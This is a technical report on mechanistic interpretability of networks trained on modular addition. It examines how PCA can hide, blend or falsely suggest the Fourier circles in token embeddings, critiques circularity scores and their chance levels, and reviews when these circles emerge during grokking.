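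Some components have equal variance because of how the network receives its inputs. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) applied PCA to the inputs of a network's first layer of neurons, over all pairs (a, b) with p = 59. In a network that receives the embeddings of a and b side by side, four components each had about 25% of the variance. In their theory, the four underlying patterns are the cosine and sine of a's angle and the cosine and sine of b's. All four have the same frequency, but they form two circles, which are equal in size because a and b play equal roles in the sum. PCA cannot reliably separate circles of equal size, so the plane of PC1 and PC2 need not show either one cleanly.

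A large gap between eigenvalues, by contrast, keeps the components stable. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, and the months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate dimension. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the season. Together these words produce large eigenvalues, so changing the statistics of the twelve month names hardly rotates the corresponding directions.

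### Do mismatched pairs explain the non-circular networks?

Zhong and colleagues found many networks whose embeddings did not look circular. In one of their two examples, the first component looked like a straight line when plotted against the tokens in a rearranged order. In the other, the first three components traced a three-dimensional figure resembling a Lissajous curve. They left both for future study.

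*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* attributes non-circular embeddings to pairs of components with mismatched frequencies. Its evidence is the nine plots described earlier, from a network trained modulo 91. Three combine components of the same frequency, and the other six combine frequency 35 with 8, or 8 with 25. (The last circle is labelled PC4 and PC5, but another plot gives PC4 a frequency of 8, so the pair is presumably PC5 and PC6.) The paper concludes that this answers all of the open problems about non-circular embeddings left by Zhong and colleagues.

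The mechanism is sound, and simple arithmetic predicts the shapes. For frequencies 8 and 25, joining tokens that are 11 apart gives a curve with three oscillations in one direction and two in the other, because 8 × 11 = 88 is 3 less than 91 and 25 × 11 = 275 is 2 more than 3 × 91. For frequencies 35 and 8, a step of 34 gives seven oscillations in one direction and one in the other. Both calculations are original to this report. Because 35 and 91 share the factor 7, the circle for frequency 35 has only 13 distinct positions with seven tokens at each, so a plot of PC1 and PC2 shows far fewer dots than there are tokens.

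This evidence is too narrow to support the claim to have settled every case. All nine plots come from one random seed, and the components in that network are in neat pairs, not interleaved. The standard plot of PC1 and PC2 shows a circle, and the Lissajous curves appear only because the other plots deliberately combine components from different pairs. The experiment shows what mismatched waves look like, but it does not include a network in which the standard plot fails.

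A second difficulty is that Zhong and colleagues define a non-circular embedding as one that forms no circle in any plane, whereas an interleaved embedding does form a circle, or at least an ellipse, once the right components are paired. It would also get the maximum value on their circularity score, which measures only whether each of the first four components is a pure wave. A network that fails on this score must have at least one impure component among those four, so interleaving cannot be the whole explanation. Interleaving could still be most of the explanation in some cases, because a small impurity is enough to fail.

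The straight line is harder to explain with mismatched pairs because it involves only one component. If the rearranged order advances by a constant step, a single-frequency component would appear as a wave, not a line. A component that appeared as a straight line would mix several frequencies, since a straight ramp over 59 tokens has 61% of its power at one frequency, 15% at twice that frequency and 7% at three times that frequency (calculated for this report).

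Frequencies related in this way do occur together. In one network, Zhong and colleagues found that each of the three main circles had a weaker companion at twice its frequency. The network trained modulo 91 also contained a group of neurons that combined multiples of 7, including 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42. The paper estimates that about a quarter of its runs had neurons of this kind. First-layer neurons add up entries of the embeddings, so the frequencies they combine must also be present in the embedding matrix, beyond the three that the PCA plots cover. These findings don't prove that the line-like component was a blend of multiples, but a Fourier transform of that component would show whether it was.

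Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, compared PCA with the Fourier transform more directly, using a network with p = 59 and d = 128. They plotted the embedding on pairs of its first ten principal components, the only ones with sizeable singular values, and in a row below on the planes of the strongest Fourier frequencies. The spacing between neighbouring tokens matched between the two rows, so one frequency dominated each pair of components. However, the match was imperfect. They call PCA "a loose approximation" of the Fourier circles, and they used the Fourier transform for the rest of their study of which circles survive training.

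Partial blending would produce this result, because each frequency would still be recognisable in its own pair of components but the rings would be less clean. The comparison is visual, and Ding and colleagues do not report how much of each component's power lay at its main frequency. The comparison shows that PCA can be imprecise even when it finds every important circle, but not how imprecise it usually is.

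### Recovering the circles

The first step is to take the Fourier transform of each component's scores and record the share of its power at each frequency. An interleaved component has one peak, at a different frequency from its neighbour's, while a blended component has two or more peaks. This check is easy and distinguishes the two failures, which often can't be told apart from the plot alone.

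If every component has a single peak, pairing them by frequency solves the problem. In the interleaved example, this means plotting PC1 against PC3 and PC2 against PC4. The two waves in a pair should also be a quarter-turn apart, so that one is at zero when the other is at its maximum or minimum.

Components with similar variances are individually unreliable, but the space they span is much more stable, because the formula for θ then involves the gap between the whole group and the components outside it. If a network has three strong circles and the variance drops sharply after PC6, the first six components can be treated as a block. To separate blended frequencies, one can then rotate the axes within the block until the scores on two of them match the cosine and sine of a chosen frequency as closely as possible. In the example with eigenvalues of 30 and 28 and m = 1, rotating the axes back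 by 22.5 degrees reduces the unwanted frequency's share from 15% to 0.03%. A trace remains because the planes are not exactly perpendicular (worked out here).

Before rotating, we can check that the circle lies in the block by summing the squared inner products of the unit-length cosine wave with each of the block's columns of U. The total is close to 1 if the block contains the wave. For a block of q components from a random embedding, it averages q/(p−1), or 0.17 for ten components and p = 59. Fuentes and colleagues measured a similar baseline in their network. Random pairs of patterns over the 113 tokens had on average 9.5% of their power within the ten waves of the five main frequencies, close to the 8.8% expected by chance.

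The rotation must stay within the leading components. Ding and colleagues point out that when d is at least p, a random embedding almost certainly contains a perfect circle of every frequency in some projection. Their own networks met this condition, so a search through all 128 dimensions would find a circle even before training.

Another approach is to separate the frequencies before applying PCA, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did for neurons. They arranged each neuron's input as a table over all pairs (a, b), used a two-dimensional Fourier transform to find the neuron's main frequency, and ran PCA on each group of neurons with the same frequency. In three of their four types of network, two components explained more than 99% of the variance within a group.

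An embedding matrix can be filtered to keep only the waves of one frequency. PCA then finds the axes of that frequency's ellipse without mixing in other frequencies. But every frequency gives an ellipse this way, even in random embeddings, so the plot means little without the frequency's Fourier power. Projecting the complete embedding onto the plane of αₖ and βₖ is a stricter test, because other frequencies can appear in the plot if their planes overlap with this one, and they hide a weak circle.

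All of these remedies require knowing the order of the tokens, which PCA does not. Someone who doesn't know the order can still use the list of variances as a warning. Two nearly equal variances followed by a clear drop are consistent with a single circle, but four similar variances in a row do not rule out interleaving or blending.

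## Telling a hidden circle from an absent one

A PCA plot may show no ring because the leading components interleave or blend the embedding's circles, or because the embedding has no clear circle. Zhong and colleagues classified their networks by a circularity score, and most came out as non-circular. How many of those actually lack circles depends on what the score measures.

### How circularity works

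To compute circularity, take the Fourier power of each of the first four principal components, keep the largest share that any single frequency has in each, and average the four shares. If vₗ(a) is the score of token a on component l, then

c = ¼ Σₗ maxₖ [ 2 |Σₐ vₗ(a) e^(2πika/p)|² / (p Σₐ vₗ(a)²) ]

where l runs from 1 to 4. The squared size of the complex sum is just the cosine part squared plus the sine part squared. A score of 1 means that all four components are pure waves.

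Zhong and colleagues count a network as circular if its circularity score is at least 99.5%. Their two main example networks scored about 99.8%. They trained each transformer for 20,000 epochs on 80% of the 3,481 pairs for p = 59, and dropped the runs that did not reach 100% validation accuracy. Of the one-layer transformers, 34.31% were circular, compared with 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. Non-circular embeddings also appeared when the researchers held attention close to constant, and were more common in a simple network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. All the transformers they kept add correctly on the held-out pairs, so a low circularity score does not imply poor accuracy.

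The threshold allows the four components together only 2% of one component's power outside their main frequencies. A network therefore fails if blending turns each of the four by 4.1 degrees or more. In a 128-dimensional embedding, a chance overlap between two circles turns the components that far once the smaller radius exceeds roughly half the larger one (calculated here). A third of the one-layer networks passed, so training probably often makes the circles' planes more nearly perpendicular than chance would, or makes the radii very unequal.

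### Wrong verdicts in both directions

Suppose an embedding consists of two perfect circles of equal size whose planes overlap slightly. PCA blends them evenly, so each of the four components has half its power at each frequency. Circularity is therefore 0.5, even though both circles are still present, each in its own plane. A network can also fail when the standard plot shows a perfect ring. If PC1 and PC2 trace one circle, and PC3 and PC4 are even blends of two others, circularity is 0.75. A clean circle on PC5 and PC6 doesn't count toward the score.

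The opposite error is also possible. An embedding made of four waves with different frequencies, none paired with a wave of the same frequency a quarter-cycle out of phase, scores exactly 1. No plane of that embedding contains a Fourier circle, because a circle needs both a cosine and a sine of the same frequency.

### The chance level of the score

Random embeddings do not score zero, because circularity keeps the best of 29 frequencies for each component. For random normal entries, a component's power at one frequency is proportional to the sum of two squared normal variables, one for the cosine and one for the sine. Such a sum follows an exponential distribution, like the lifetime of a bulb that fails at a constant rate. With 29 bulbs of average lifetime 1, the first failure comes after 1/29 on average, the next after a further 1/28, and so on. The last bulb therefore fails after

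H₂₉ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/29 ≈ 3.96

on average. The 29 lifetimes add up to 29 on average, and the shares are independent of the total, so the largest share averages H₂₉/29, or about 0.14. That is four times the average share of 0.034. Most random embeddings with p = 59 should score between 0.10 and 0.17. The chance level is about 0.08 for p = 113 and 0.27 for p = 23 (all worked out here).

The same formula applies to circles of equal size. If m equal circles lie in perpendicular planes, PCA returns arbitrary directions in the 2m-dimensional space they span, and the expected score is Hₘ/m, which is 0.75 for two circles, 0.61 for three and 0.46 for five.

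If an embedding has equal circles at all 29 frequencies, its expected score is 0.14, the same as for random numbers. Every token is equally far from every other, so no order of the tokens is special. The circles are perfect, but they give no information about what the network has learned. A circle is informative only if it is much larger than the circles at most other frequencies.

### Measuring the plane

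A better test looks at the plane of αₖ and βₖ for each frequency k, without relying on individual components. Three measurements show whether it holds a circle:

- the Fourier power at k, which gives the circle's size relative to the whole embedding;
- the axis ratio of the ellipse, which is 1 for a circle;
- the purity of the plane. To get this, project the whole centred embedding onto the plane and compute the share of the projected variance that lies at frequency k.

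The total variance in the plane is the Fourier power divided by the purity.

The table below shows these measurements for five invented embeddings with p = 59 and d = 128. "Overlapping" means that the vectors of two circles have a cosine similarity of 0.088, the typical value by chance.

| Embedding | Circularity | Power at strongest frequency | Axis ratio | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular circles, radii 3 and 2 | 1.00 | 69% | 1.0 | 100% |
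| Radii 3, 2 and 2, the smaller two overlapping | 0.75 | 53% | 1.0 | 100% |
| Two equal circles, overlapping | 0.50 | 50% | 1.0 | 99% |
| Four single waves, lengths 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 | 1.00 | 34% | a line | no plane |
| Random numbers | 0.14 | about 4% | about 1.1 | about 70% |

In the embedding with two equal circles, the points plotted on either Fourier plane form a ring, deviating from it by at most 9% of its radius. But this embedding scores well below the four single waves on circularity, even though the single waves contain no circle.

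The earlier check for a wave in a block of components extends to both waves of a circle. Let F be the matrix whose two columns are the unit-length cosine and sine of frequency k, and let U_q be the first q columns of U, the unit-length scores. The two singular values of FᵀU_q are the cosines of the angles between the Fourier plane and the span of the q components. If both angles are zero, the components contain both waves, however badly they mix them. If the angles are 0 and 90 degrees, one wave is present and the other is missing. If both are 90 degrees, any circle at frequency k is in later components.

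This calculation compares patterns over the tokens rather than directions in embedding space, where overlap with the leading components would be high even by chance. The vector αₖ is a weighted sum of embeddings, so it tends to point along those components whatever the weights are. In the earlier example with radii 3, 2 and 1, the first four components hold 93% of the variance, so about 93% of the squared length of αₖ would lie in their span even after a random shuffle of the tokens. For patterns over the tokens, the chance level is only 4/58, or 7% (worked out here).

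*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) applies a similar subspace measure to hidden features. Its "Fourier fraction" is the share of the features' variance, over all pairs (a, b), that depends only on a + b. It needs no search because it pools all frequencies, and a random feature would score only about 1/(p + 1). For an embedding matrix, an analyst has to choose a few frequencies, because all the waves together can describe any pattern over p tokens and pooling them would always give 100%.

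No set of directions can hold more variance than the same number of leading principal components, so PCA gives an upper limit on the variance that a chosen set of Fourier directions can hold. Gurnee and colleagues compared the Fourier waves in their character counts with this limit. However, the ratio of Fourier variance to PCA variance can be high by chance. In a random embedding with p = 59 and d = 128, the two strongest frequencies hold roughly half as much variance as the first four components (calculated here).

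### Comparing with shuffled tokens

A random embedding can score well on roundness and purity. With 128 dimensions, its ellipses have an axis ratio of only about 1.1, because two random vectors with that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. Its purity at a typical frequency is about d/(d + p − 3), where d is the embedding width and p is the modulus. For p = 59, this is 36% at width 32, 70% at width 128 and 90% at width 512. Zhong and colleagues' experiments cover this range of widths. At width 512, a random embedding would therefore show a fairly clean ring on a plane fitted to it, but it can be recognized as random by its low Fourier power, about 3.4% per frequency.

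Shuffling the tokens provides a control specific to the network being studied. The shuffle randomly reassigns the rows of the embedding matrix to tokens, keeping each row intact, and the measurements are then repeated. PCA does not depend on the order of the rows, so any drop in the fit comes from the lost order. In the example with radii 3, 2 and 1, the strongest frequency would account for roughly 8% of the variance after a shuffle, compared with 64% before.

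The control has to repeat the whole search, including the choice of frequency. Suppose one component has 16% of its power at frequency 17. If the analyst chose that frequency in advance, random scores would reach that share less than 1% of the time. If 17 was simply the best of the 29 frequencies, random scores would do as well about 21% of the time. Significance at the 5% level requires a share of about 10% for a frequency chosen in advance and 20% for the best of 29 (calculated here). Trying many pairs of components and keeping the best-looking ring raises the chance level further.

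The shuffle must be random. Multiplying every token by the same number mod p also rearranges the labels, but it only turns one frequency into another and leaves the best fit unchanged.

Fuentes and colleagues had the selection problem with a different quantity, how much later layers distort each Fourier plane. The five main frequencies had lower distortion than most of 20 random planes (rank test, p < 0.001). They still treat the comparison as descriptive, partly because they had picked the five frequencies for their role in the network.

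A topological test can look for a circle without using the order of the tokens. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues counted the holes in clouds of 3,481 points, one for each pair (a, b), taken from the hidden layers and outputs of their networks. A circle has one loop, a filled disc has none, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed void. The method sometimes classified outputs as discs, but in every case they checked by hand, the cloud had a hole too small for the method to detect. A missing loop is therefore weak evidence that there is no circle. The test also can't identify a loop's frequency, so it complements the Fourier measurements but can't replace them.

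### Rings with fewer points than tokens

When p is not prime, a perfect Fourier circle may have fewer points than there are tokens. In the network trained modulo 91, the circle of frequency 35 has only 13 points, because 35/91 = 5/13 and the angle of token a depends only on a mod 13. Each point is shared by a group of seven tokens called a coset, such as 0, 13, 26, 39, 52, 65 and 78.

This circle scores perfectly on every measurement above, since its waves are pure and its ellipse can be perfectly round. But 0 and 13 fall on the same point of the circle, so the network needs other frequencies to compute the sum. In this network, frequencies 8 and 25 distinguish all 91 tokens.

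A circle of frequency k has p / gcd(k, p) distinct points. For p = 91, nine of the 45 frequencies collapse to fewer than 91 points. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that networks learned all frequencies about equally often across 100,000 runs with p = 91, so roughly one circle in five should be collapsed. With p = 66 = 2 × 3 × 11, however, the networks more often learned frequencies that produce exact cosets.

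Some of those frequencies barely form a ring. With p = 66, frequency 22 puts the tokens on the corners of a triangle. Frequency 33 puts the even numbers on one point and the odd numbers on another, because its cosine alternates between 1 and −1. Its sine is zero everywhere, so it needs only one component. The formula for circularity assumes an odd modulus and would give this component a score of 2 (calculated for this report).

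### Grids

Small embeddings can support addition without any circle. Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, trained networks with p = 17 and only two embedding dimensions, so a single plot shows the whole embedding and PCA cannot hide a circle. The networks add the two embeddings and pass the sum through one hidden layer of 32 neurons. Some embeddings formed circles, but more often they formed a grid or an imperfect grid.

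In an invented example of addition on a grid, token x + 4y (mod 17) is at column x and row y, so one step right adds 1 and one step up adds 4. Token 9 is at (1, 2) and token 7 is at (3, 1). Their positions sum to (4, 3), where the label is 4 + 12 = 16, the right answer. The pair 8 + 8 lands on (0, 4), which is also labeled 16. Later layers can learn to map each position to its answer because no position has more than one, even though several positions can share the same answer.

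Muşat trained 100 networks at each of four weight decay settings and found circles in 0, 1, 12 and 18 of them. In the three settings where circles occurred, the networks with circles had average validation accuracies of 77%, 66% and 60%, compared with 35%, 52% and 47% for networks with other arrangements. Grids with fewer imperfections generalised better, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.92. Muşat attributes both circles and grids to forces between pairs of embeddings.

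To detect circles, Muşat checks that the furthest token is less than 1.2 times as far from the origin as the nearest. A circle can pass this test with up to about 0.8% of its power in a second frequency (calculated here), so the test is about as strict as Zhong and colleagues' threshold. But it ignores the order of the tokens, so tokens scattered at random around a ring would also pass.

These networks are very different from the ones Zhong and colleagues studied. With two dimensions, they have room for at most one circle, and none of their average accuracies came near 100%. Still, grids may be a source of the straight-line component that Zhong and colleagues found, because a line of evenly spaced tokens is a one-dimensional grid. If so, that component would be a real alternative to a circle, not a blend of hidden circles.

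### Circles in another order or a later layer

A search over ordinary frequencies can miss a circle whose tokens follow a different order. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on many tasks of the form ax + by mod 29. Each model had to infer a and b from examples in its input, which requires multiplication as well as addition.

Taking logarithms turns multiplication of nonzero numbers mod 29 into addition mod 28. Every nonzero number mod 29 is a power of 27, and its logarithm is the exponent. For instance, 27² leaves remainder 4 and 27⁴ leaves remainder 16, so the logarithms of 4 and 16 are 2 and 4.

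In the two-layer models, the numbers with even logarithms formed one circle in the leading components, and those with odd logarithms formed another. In the first three components, the two groups lay in separate planes, with 0 between them. A ring ordered by even logarithms, in steps of two, would begin 1, 4, 16, 6, 24, 9, which looks random to anyone expecting a constant difference. He et al. do not know why the models separate even logarithms from odd ones.

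Circularity would miss this structure, because a pure wave in the logarithm has at most 1/7 (14%) of its power at any one ordinary frequency, while a random component with p = 29 averages 23% at its best frequency. The component that separates even from odd logarithms has exactly 1/14 of its power at each of the 14 frequencies. The 1/7 and 1/14 figures follow from a classical result on Gauss sums, which are Fourier transforms of waves in the logarithm (worked out here). A circularity score far below chance can therefore be a sign of structure in another ordering of the tokens. Sorting them by logarithm and running the same tests with period 28 would reveal a wave in the logarithm.

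The four-layer model's embeddings showed no such circles in their leading components, but an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions) in the second layer did show structure. He et al. fed that head all pairs (x, y) and applied PCA to its output, which formed a circle made of smaller circles, ordered by the logarithms of x and y. The two-layer model also had such a head, in its first layer.

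A network can still form a circle if its embedding is featureless. When the token embeddings are all equally far apart, a single weight matrix can project them onto a circle in any order, so the circle forms in the layer that uses it. He et al. judged the four-layer embeddings by their leading principal components, so smaller circles could also be present in lower-ranked components.

### Is there a network with no circle in any plane?

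Zhong and colleagues define a non-circular embedding as one that forms no circle in any plane. Taken literally, this definition almost certainly fits none of their networks of width 128. Ding and colleagues' point about random embeddings also applies to trained ones, so some plane contains a perfect circle of any given frequency unless training has reduced some direction to exactly zero. That circle may be tiny, though. If the directions it needs have singular values 1% as large as those of the main components, its radius is about 1% of a main circle's (calculated here). The definition therefore needs a minimum circle size, such as a share of the variance well above the level for shuffled tokens.

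Even with a minimum size, circularity can't establish that an embedding has no circle. The counts don't show how impure the failing networks' components are. The non-circular group could include networks with slightly blended circles, evenly blended circles, circles beyond PC4, or no large circles.

Evidence from neurons suggests that many deeper networks do contain circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* found that the inputs to first-layer neurons were close to pure waves at every depth from one to four layers. In its simplest networks, those inputs are weighted sums of embedding entries, so if a neuron's input is a wave of frequency k, its weights define a direction in the embedding along which the tokens trace that wave. Two such neurons with the same frequency but different phases define a plane in which the tokens trace an ellipse,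 which rescaling turns into a circle. Replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted waves left accuracy at 100% over a wide range of training settings.

That argument doesn't settle how large the circles are, because a neuron with large weights can read a small circle. The networks were also trained with different settings, including much weaker weight decay, than the networks Zhong and colleagues counted. On the other hand, Muşat's grids show that a network can partly learn addition without a circle, and the straight-line component may be a related case.

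The published counts are best read as rough upper limits on the share of networks that lacked large circles: about 66% of the one-layer transformers and between 88% and 94% of the deeper ones. The true figures could be much lower, and measuring the power, roundness and purity of each Fourier plane in the networks that failed would show by how much.

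## What the leading components show from checkpoint to checkpoint

The best-known pictures of a Fourier circle forming come from Liu and colleagues, who plotted PC1 against PC2 at several stages of training. Later studies timed the surrounding events more precisely and found that a network can begin using its Fourier frequencies thousands of steps before test accuracy rises, and that its embeddings can keep losing surplus directions for thousands of steps afterwards. When a ring becomes visible in the plot depends largely on how much variance the embeddings have in other directions.

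### From cloud to ring

Liu and colleagues trained a transformer to add modulo 53 (a later post by one of them gives the modulus as 59). The model embedded each of the two numbers as a 256-dimensional vector, and a final linear layer chose the answer from the transformer's output. The input had no symbols for "+" or "=", so every row of the embedding matrix represented a number.

Early in training, the network fitted its training pairs perfectly but did not generalise at all. The plot of PC1 against PC2 showed no structure at that stage, and neither did t-SNE, which tries to place points close together if they are close in the full space. Because t-SNE takes more than two directions into account, this result makes it less likely that there was a large, clean circle on PC3 and PC4. Both methods could still have missed a small circle, since unrelated variation in the other directions also affects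 the distances that t-SNE uses.

Validation accuracy then began to rise, and when it became perfect, the first two components showed a circle. The plots are snapshots, so they do not show whether the circle formed before, during or after the rise. Some of the structure is already visible when the initial embeddings are projected onto the final axes.

### Counting the dimensions in use

A second measurement by Liu and colleagues covers 100 random seeds and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a plot. Let qᵢ be the share of the embeddings' variance on component i. The entropy of these shares is

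S = −Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ

and the effective dimension is e^S. If n components have equal shares and the rest have none, the effective dimension is exactly n. A single circle therefore gives 2, and three equal circles give 6. With radii of 3, 2 and 1, as in the earlier example, the shares are 32.1%, 14.3% and 3.6%, each occurring twice. The entropy is then 1.52 and the effective dimension about 4.6, because the smallest circle has little weight (worked out here).

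Across the seeds, the entropy rose until the networks generalised and then fell sharply. If the embeddings started as independent random numbers, the rise can't have been large. We calculate that such numbers give an effective dimension of about 47 for 53 tokens and 256 columns. The maximum is 52, so the effective dimension could fall much further than it could rise.

Liu and colleagues interpret the fall in effective dimension as a sign that the network has found a low-dimensional structure, which the later layers then use instead of the other directions. The curve is consistent with this interpretation, but it can't show that the structure is a circle. Effective dimension doesn't depend on which token has which embedding, and it would fall to 1 if the tokens were spaced along a straight line.

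The entropy-based effective dimension also responds slowly, so a ring may be visible well before the entropy has finished falling. Suppose one circle holds half of the variance and the other half is spread evenly over 50 further directions. PC1 and PC2 each have 25 times the variance of any other component, which makes the ring obvious, but the effective dimension is still 20 (calculated here).

### The mechanism grows before test accuracy does

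Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies their finished network relied on, so they could look for the circles' effects directly. They applied a Fourier transform to the outputs of earlier checkpoints over all pairs (a, b) and computed two losses, or measures of error.

- Restricted loss keeps only the constant and the terms for a + b at the five frequencies. It falls when those frequencies become sufficient to give the right answer.
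- Excluded loss removes the five frequencies and keeps everything else. They computed it on the training pairs, where it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

Training divided into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | flat |
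| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

Over 8,000 epochs, the network moved from memorised answers to Fourier addition, with almost no sign of the change in the training or test loss. The sum of its squared weights fell smoothly over the same period, then sharply during cleanup, when the network lost what remained of the memorised solution.

The losses can't be used to make forecasts during training, because computing them requires the final frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, reports that researchers usually work out the finished mechanism first and then apply measures based on it to earlier checkpoints.

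Nanda and colleagues also tracked the embedding matrix, using the Gini coefficient of its Fourier components. This coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few account for nearly all the strength. It stayed roughly flat during memorisation and rose sharply during cleanup. The embeddings' spectrum therefore became concentrated in a few frequencies at about the time test loss fell, long after the five frequencies had begun to contribute.

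Because these are measurements of losses and spectra, any description of a PCA plot of the same checkpoints is an inference. A falling restricted loss implies that the embeddings carry usable waves at the five frequencies, but those waves may be small, because later layers can amplify a small circle. During circuit formation, the network could therefore be using the circles while other directions, some left over from memorisation, still held more variance. PC1 and PC2 would then show those other directions, and the circles would appear in the plot only after the network had begun using them.

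### How large a circle has to be

The length of that lag depends on the kind of clutter. The easiest case to calculate is a single circle added to independent random numbers. Random matrix theory shows that the circle appears in the leading components only if its variance exceeds about 2/√(pd) times that of the noise. With p = 113 and d = 128, as in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, this threshold is 1.7% of the noise variance, and with p = 53 and d = 256 it is almost the same.

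The table shows what happens above the threshold for p = 113 and d = 128. All the figures in this part were calculated for this report from formulas for very large tables, so they are rough near the threshold.

| Circle's share of variance | PC1's power at the circle's frequency | Scatter of the dots ÷ radius of the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 70% | 0.47 |
| 10% | 86% | 0.29 |
| 25% | 95% | 0.16 |
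| 50% | 98% | 0.09 |

When the circle accounts for 2% of the variance, the plot is a cloud. At 10% it is a ragged ring with an empty middle, even though noise makes up the other 90%. Random noise spreads over more than a hundred directions and has little variance in any one of them, so its total variance is a poor guide to whether it will hide a circle. The ring would lower the effective dimension only slightly, from about 72 to about 66.

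Several circles are harder to see than one. Five circles with 2% of the variance each hold 10% in total, as much as the ragged ring in the table, but only about a quarter of PC1's power would come from any of them. If the circles are equal in size, PCA also blends them, as described earlier.

Variance unrelated to a circle hides it more easily when concentrated in one direction than when spread across many as noise. For example, if memorisation has left 10% of the variance along a single direction and a circle has 15%, each of the circle's two components has 7.5%. The leftover direction therefore becomes PC1, and the circle moves to PC2 and PC3. The standard plot of PC1 against PC2 then shows no ring, although a plot of PC2 against PC3 would show a clean one.

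Weight decay affects which kind of clutter a network has. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained transformers on addition modulo 97 with the same learning rate and weight decay as Nanda and colleagues. They point out that these settings multiply every weight by 0.999 at each step, which shrinks the initial random values to 2% of their size by step 4,000. Little of this noise survives to the end of circuit formation, so any components that rank above the circles must have come from training. Liu and colleagues applied weight decay only to the layers after the embeddings, so the embeddings' random starting values could persist until the gradients changed them. The table above therefore probably describes their plots better.

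A Fourier transform of the embeddings can detect a circle from a much weaker signal than PCA can. In a random embedding with p = 113 and d = 128, the average frequency has 1.8% of the power and the strongest of the 56 has about 2.2%. A circle would stand out from that background once it held about 0.5% of the variance, a third of what PCA needs to show even a faint trace. The transform is more sensitive because it uses the order of the tokens, which lets it add up the evidence for a given wave across all 128 columns.

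If this reasoning is right, measures that use token order should detect the circles earlier in training than measures based only on distances or variances. Studies from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough check.

### Signs that use the order of the tokens

Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, trained a simple network with p = 53 on half of all pairs. At several epochs they drew a heatmap of the cosine similarity between every two embeddings, with the tokens in numerical order. The heatmap was random at the start. Faint stripes parallel to the diagonal appeared at epoch 300, when training accuracy reached its maximum, and were clearer at epoch 450, when test accuracy began to rise. The stripes were sharp by epoch 1,200.

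Such stripes mean that the similarity of two tokens depends on their difference, which is the condition under which the principal components are waves. The heatmap showed this structure forming before the network generalised. Weak structure is easy to see in a heatmap because each stripe repeats one difference 53 times and the eye averages over the repeats. When Salah and Yevick froze the embeddings at their random starting values, no pattern developed and the network did not grok. However, they judged the stripes by eye, and embeddings that produce faint stripes could still look like a cloud in a PCA plot.

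Mehendale and Chopra measured when Nanda and colleagues' restricted and excluded losses changed in 29 networks that generalised, using checkpoints 250 steps apart. All 29 fitted their training pairs within 250 steps but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. On average, restricted loss was halfway down about 1,970 steps before that point, and excluded loss was halfway up about 1,030 steps before it. The mechanism therefore develops before test accuracy reaches 95% in more than one run, and not only when p = 113.

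Early signs of periodicity can also appear in networks that never generalise. Mehendale and Chopra also computed a score for how strongly the embeddings concentrate on a few frequencies. It rose before the 95% mark in nearly every network that generalised, but it also rose in all seven that only memorised. Researchers would need similar comparison runs before using a growing peak in the Fourier spectrum, or a ring emerging in a PCA plot, to predict generalisation.

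### Signs that ignore the order

Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, looked for loops in the cloud of token embeddings without projecting it onto any components. Their method, persistent homology, joins every pair of points within a given distance of each other, then gradually increases that distance. A loop appears when the joined points first enclose a hole and disappears when the hole fills in. Loops that last over a wider range of distances are more prominent.

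In Tang and colleagues' two-layer transformers with p = 197, the most prominent loop had a persistence of about 0.08 throughout memorisation and 0.20 to 0.25 after generalisation. Networks trained on less data generalised later, and their loops also strengthened later. When Tang and colleagues shuffled 20% or more of the training labels, the transformers did not generalise within 60,000 steps, and the relation between loops and accuracy largely vanished. This result makes it unlikely that long training alone causes loops to grow.

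The order of events comes from comparing step-to-step changes in test accuracy with changes in topology. In the transformers, accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before topology. In a network without attention, the two changed at about the same time. The lag is only two checkpoints long, since checkpoints were saved every 500 steps, and the timing plots for the transformers track how closely the tokens are connected rather than the loop itself. The result is good evidence that the loop does not become prominent long before generalisation, but weaker evidence that the delay is exactly 1,000 steps.

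The embedding measurements by Mehendale and Chopra come closest to testing the inferred lag of PCA. They kept only the strongest directions of the embedding matrix, which are nearly the same as its leading principal components, and counted how many the network needed to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values. About 500 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, when it was 82%, the network needed about 20 directions. The count fell around the time accuracy reached 95% and kept falling, to about 8 at the end of training. Four circles require eight directions, and about four frequencies held 90% of the embeddings' Fourier power.

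At 82% accuracy, the network depended on some directions that ranked as low as twentieth by variance. A plot of PC1 against PC2 could have shown only a small part of what it used. The count does not show whether those lower directions contained parts of the circles or remnants of memorisation, so it supports the inference without proving it.

These studies define the moment of generalisation differently, which can change the apparent order of events. In the 29 networks, test accuracy took about 3,000 steps to climb from 16% to 97%. An event in the middle of that climb comes after generalisation with a 50% threshold but before it with a 95% threshold. Many of the leads and lags reported here are shorter than the climb.

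### When the effective dimension falls

Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked nearly the same quantity as Liu and colleagues. The only apparent difference is that Truong did not centre the embeddings. The main experiments used simple networks with p = 59 and d = 128, and Truong held their overall weight size fixed at various levels. In the settings that generalised fastest, the embeddings had an effective dimension of about 50 when test accuracy passed 90% and about 7 after long training. The fall to about 7 typically took 18,000 steps, about as long as the network had taken to generalise.

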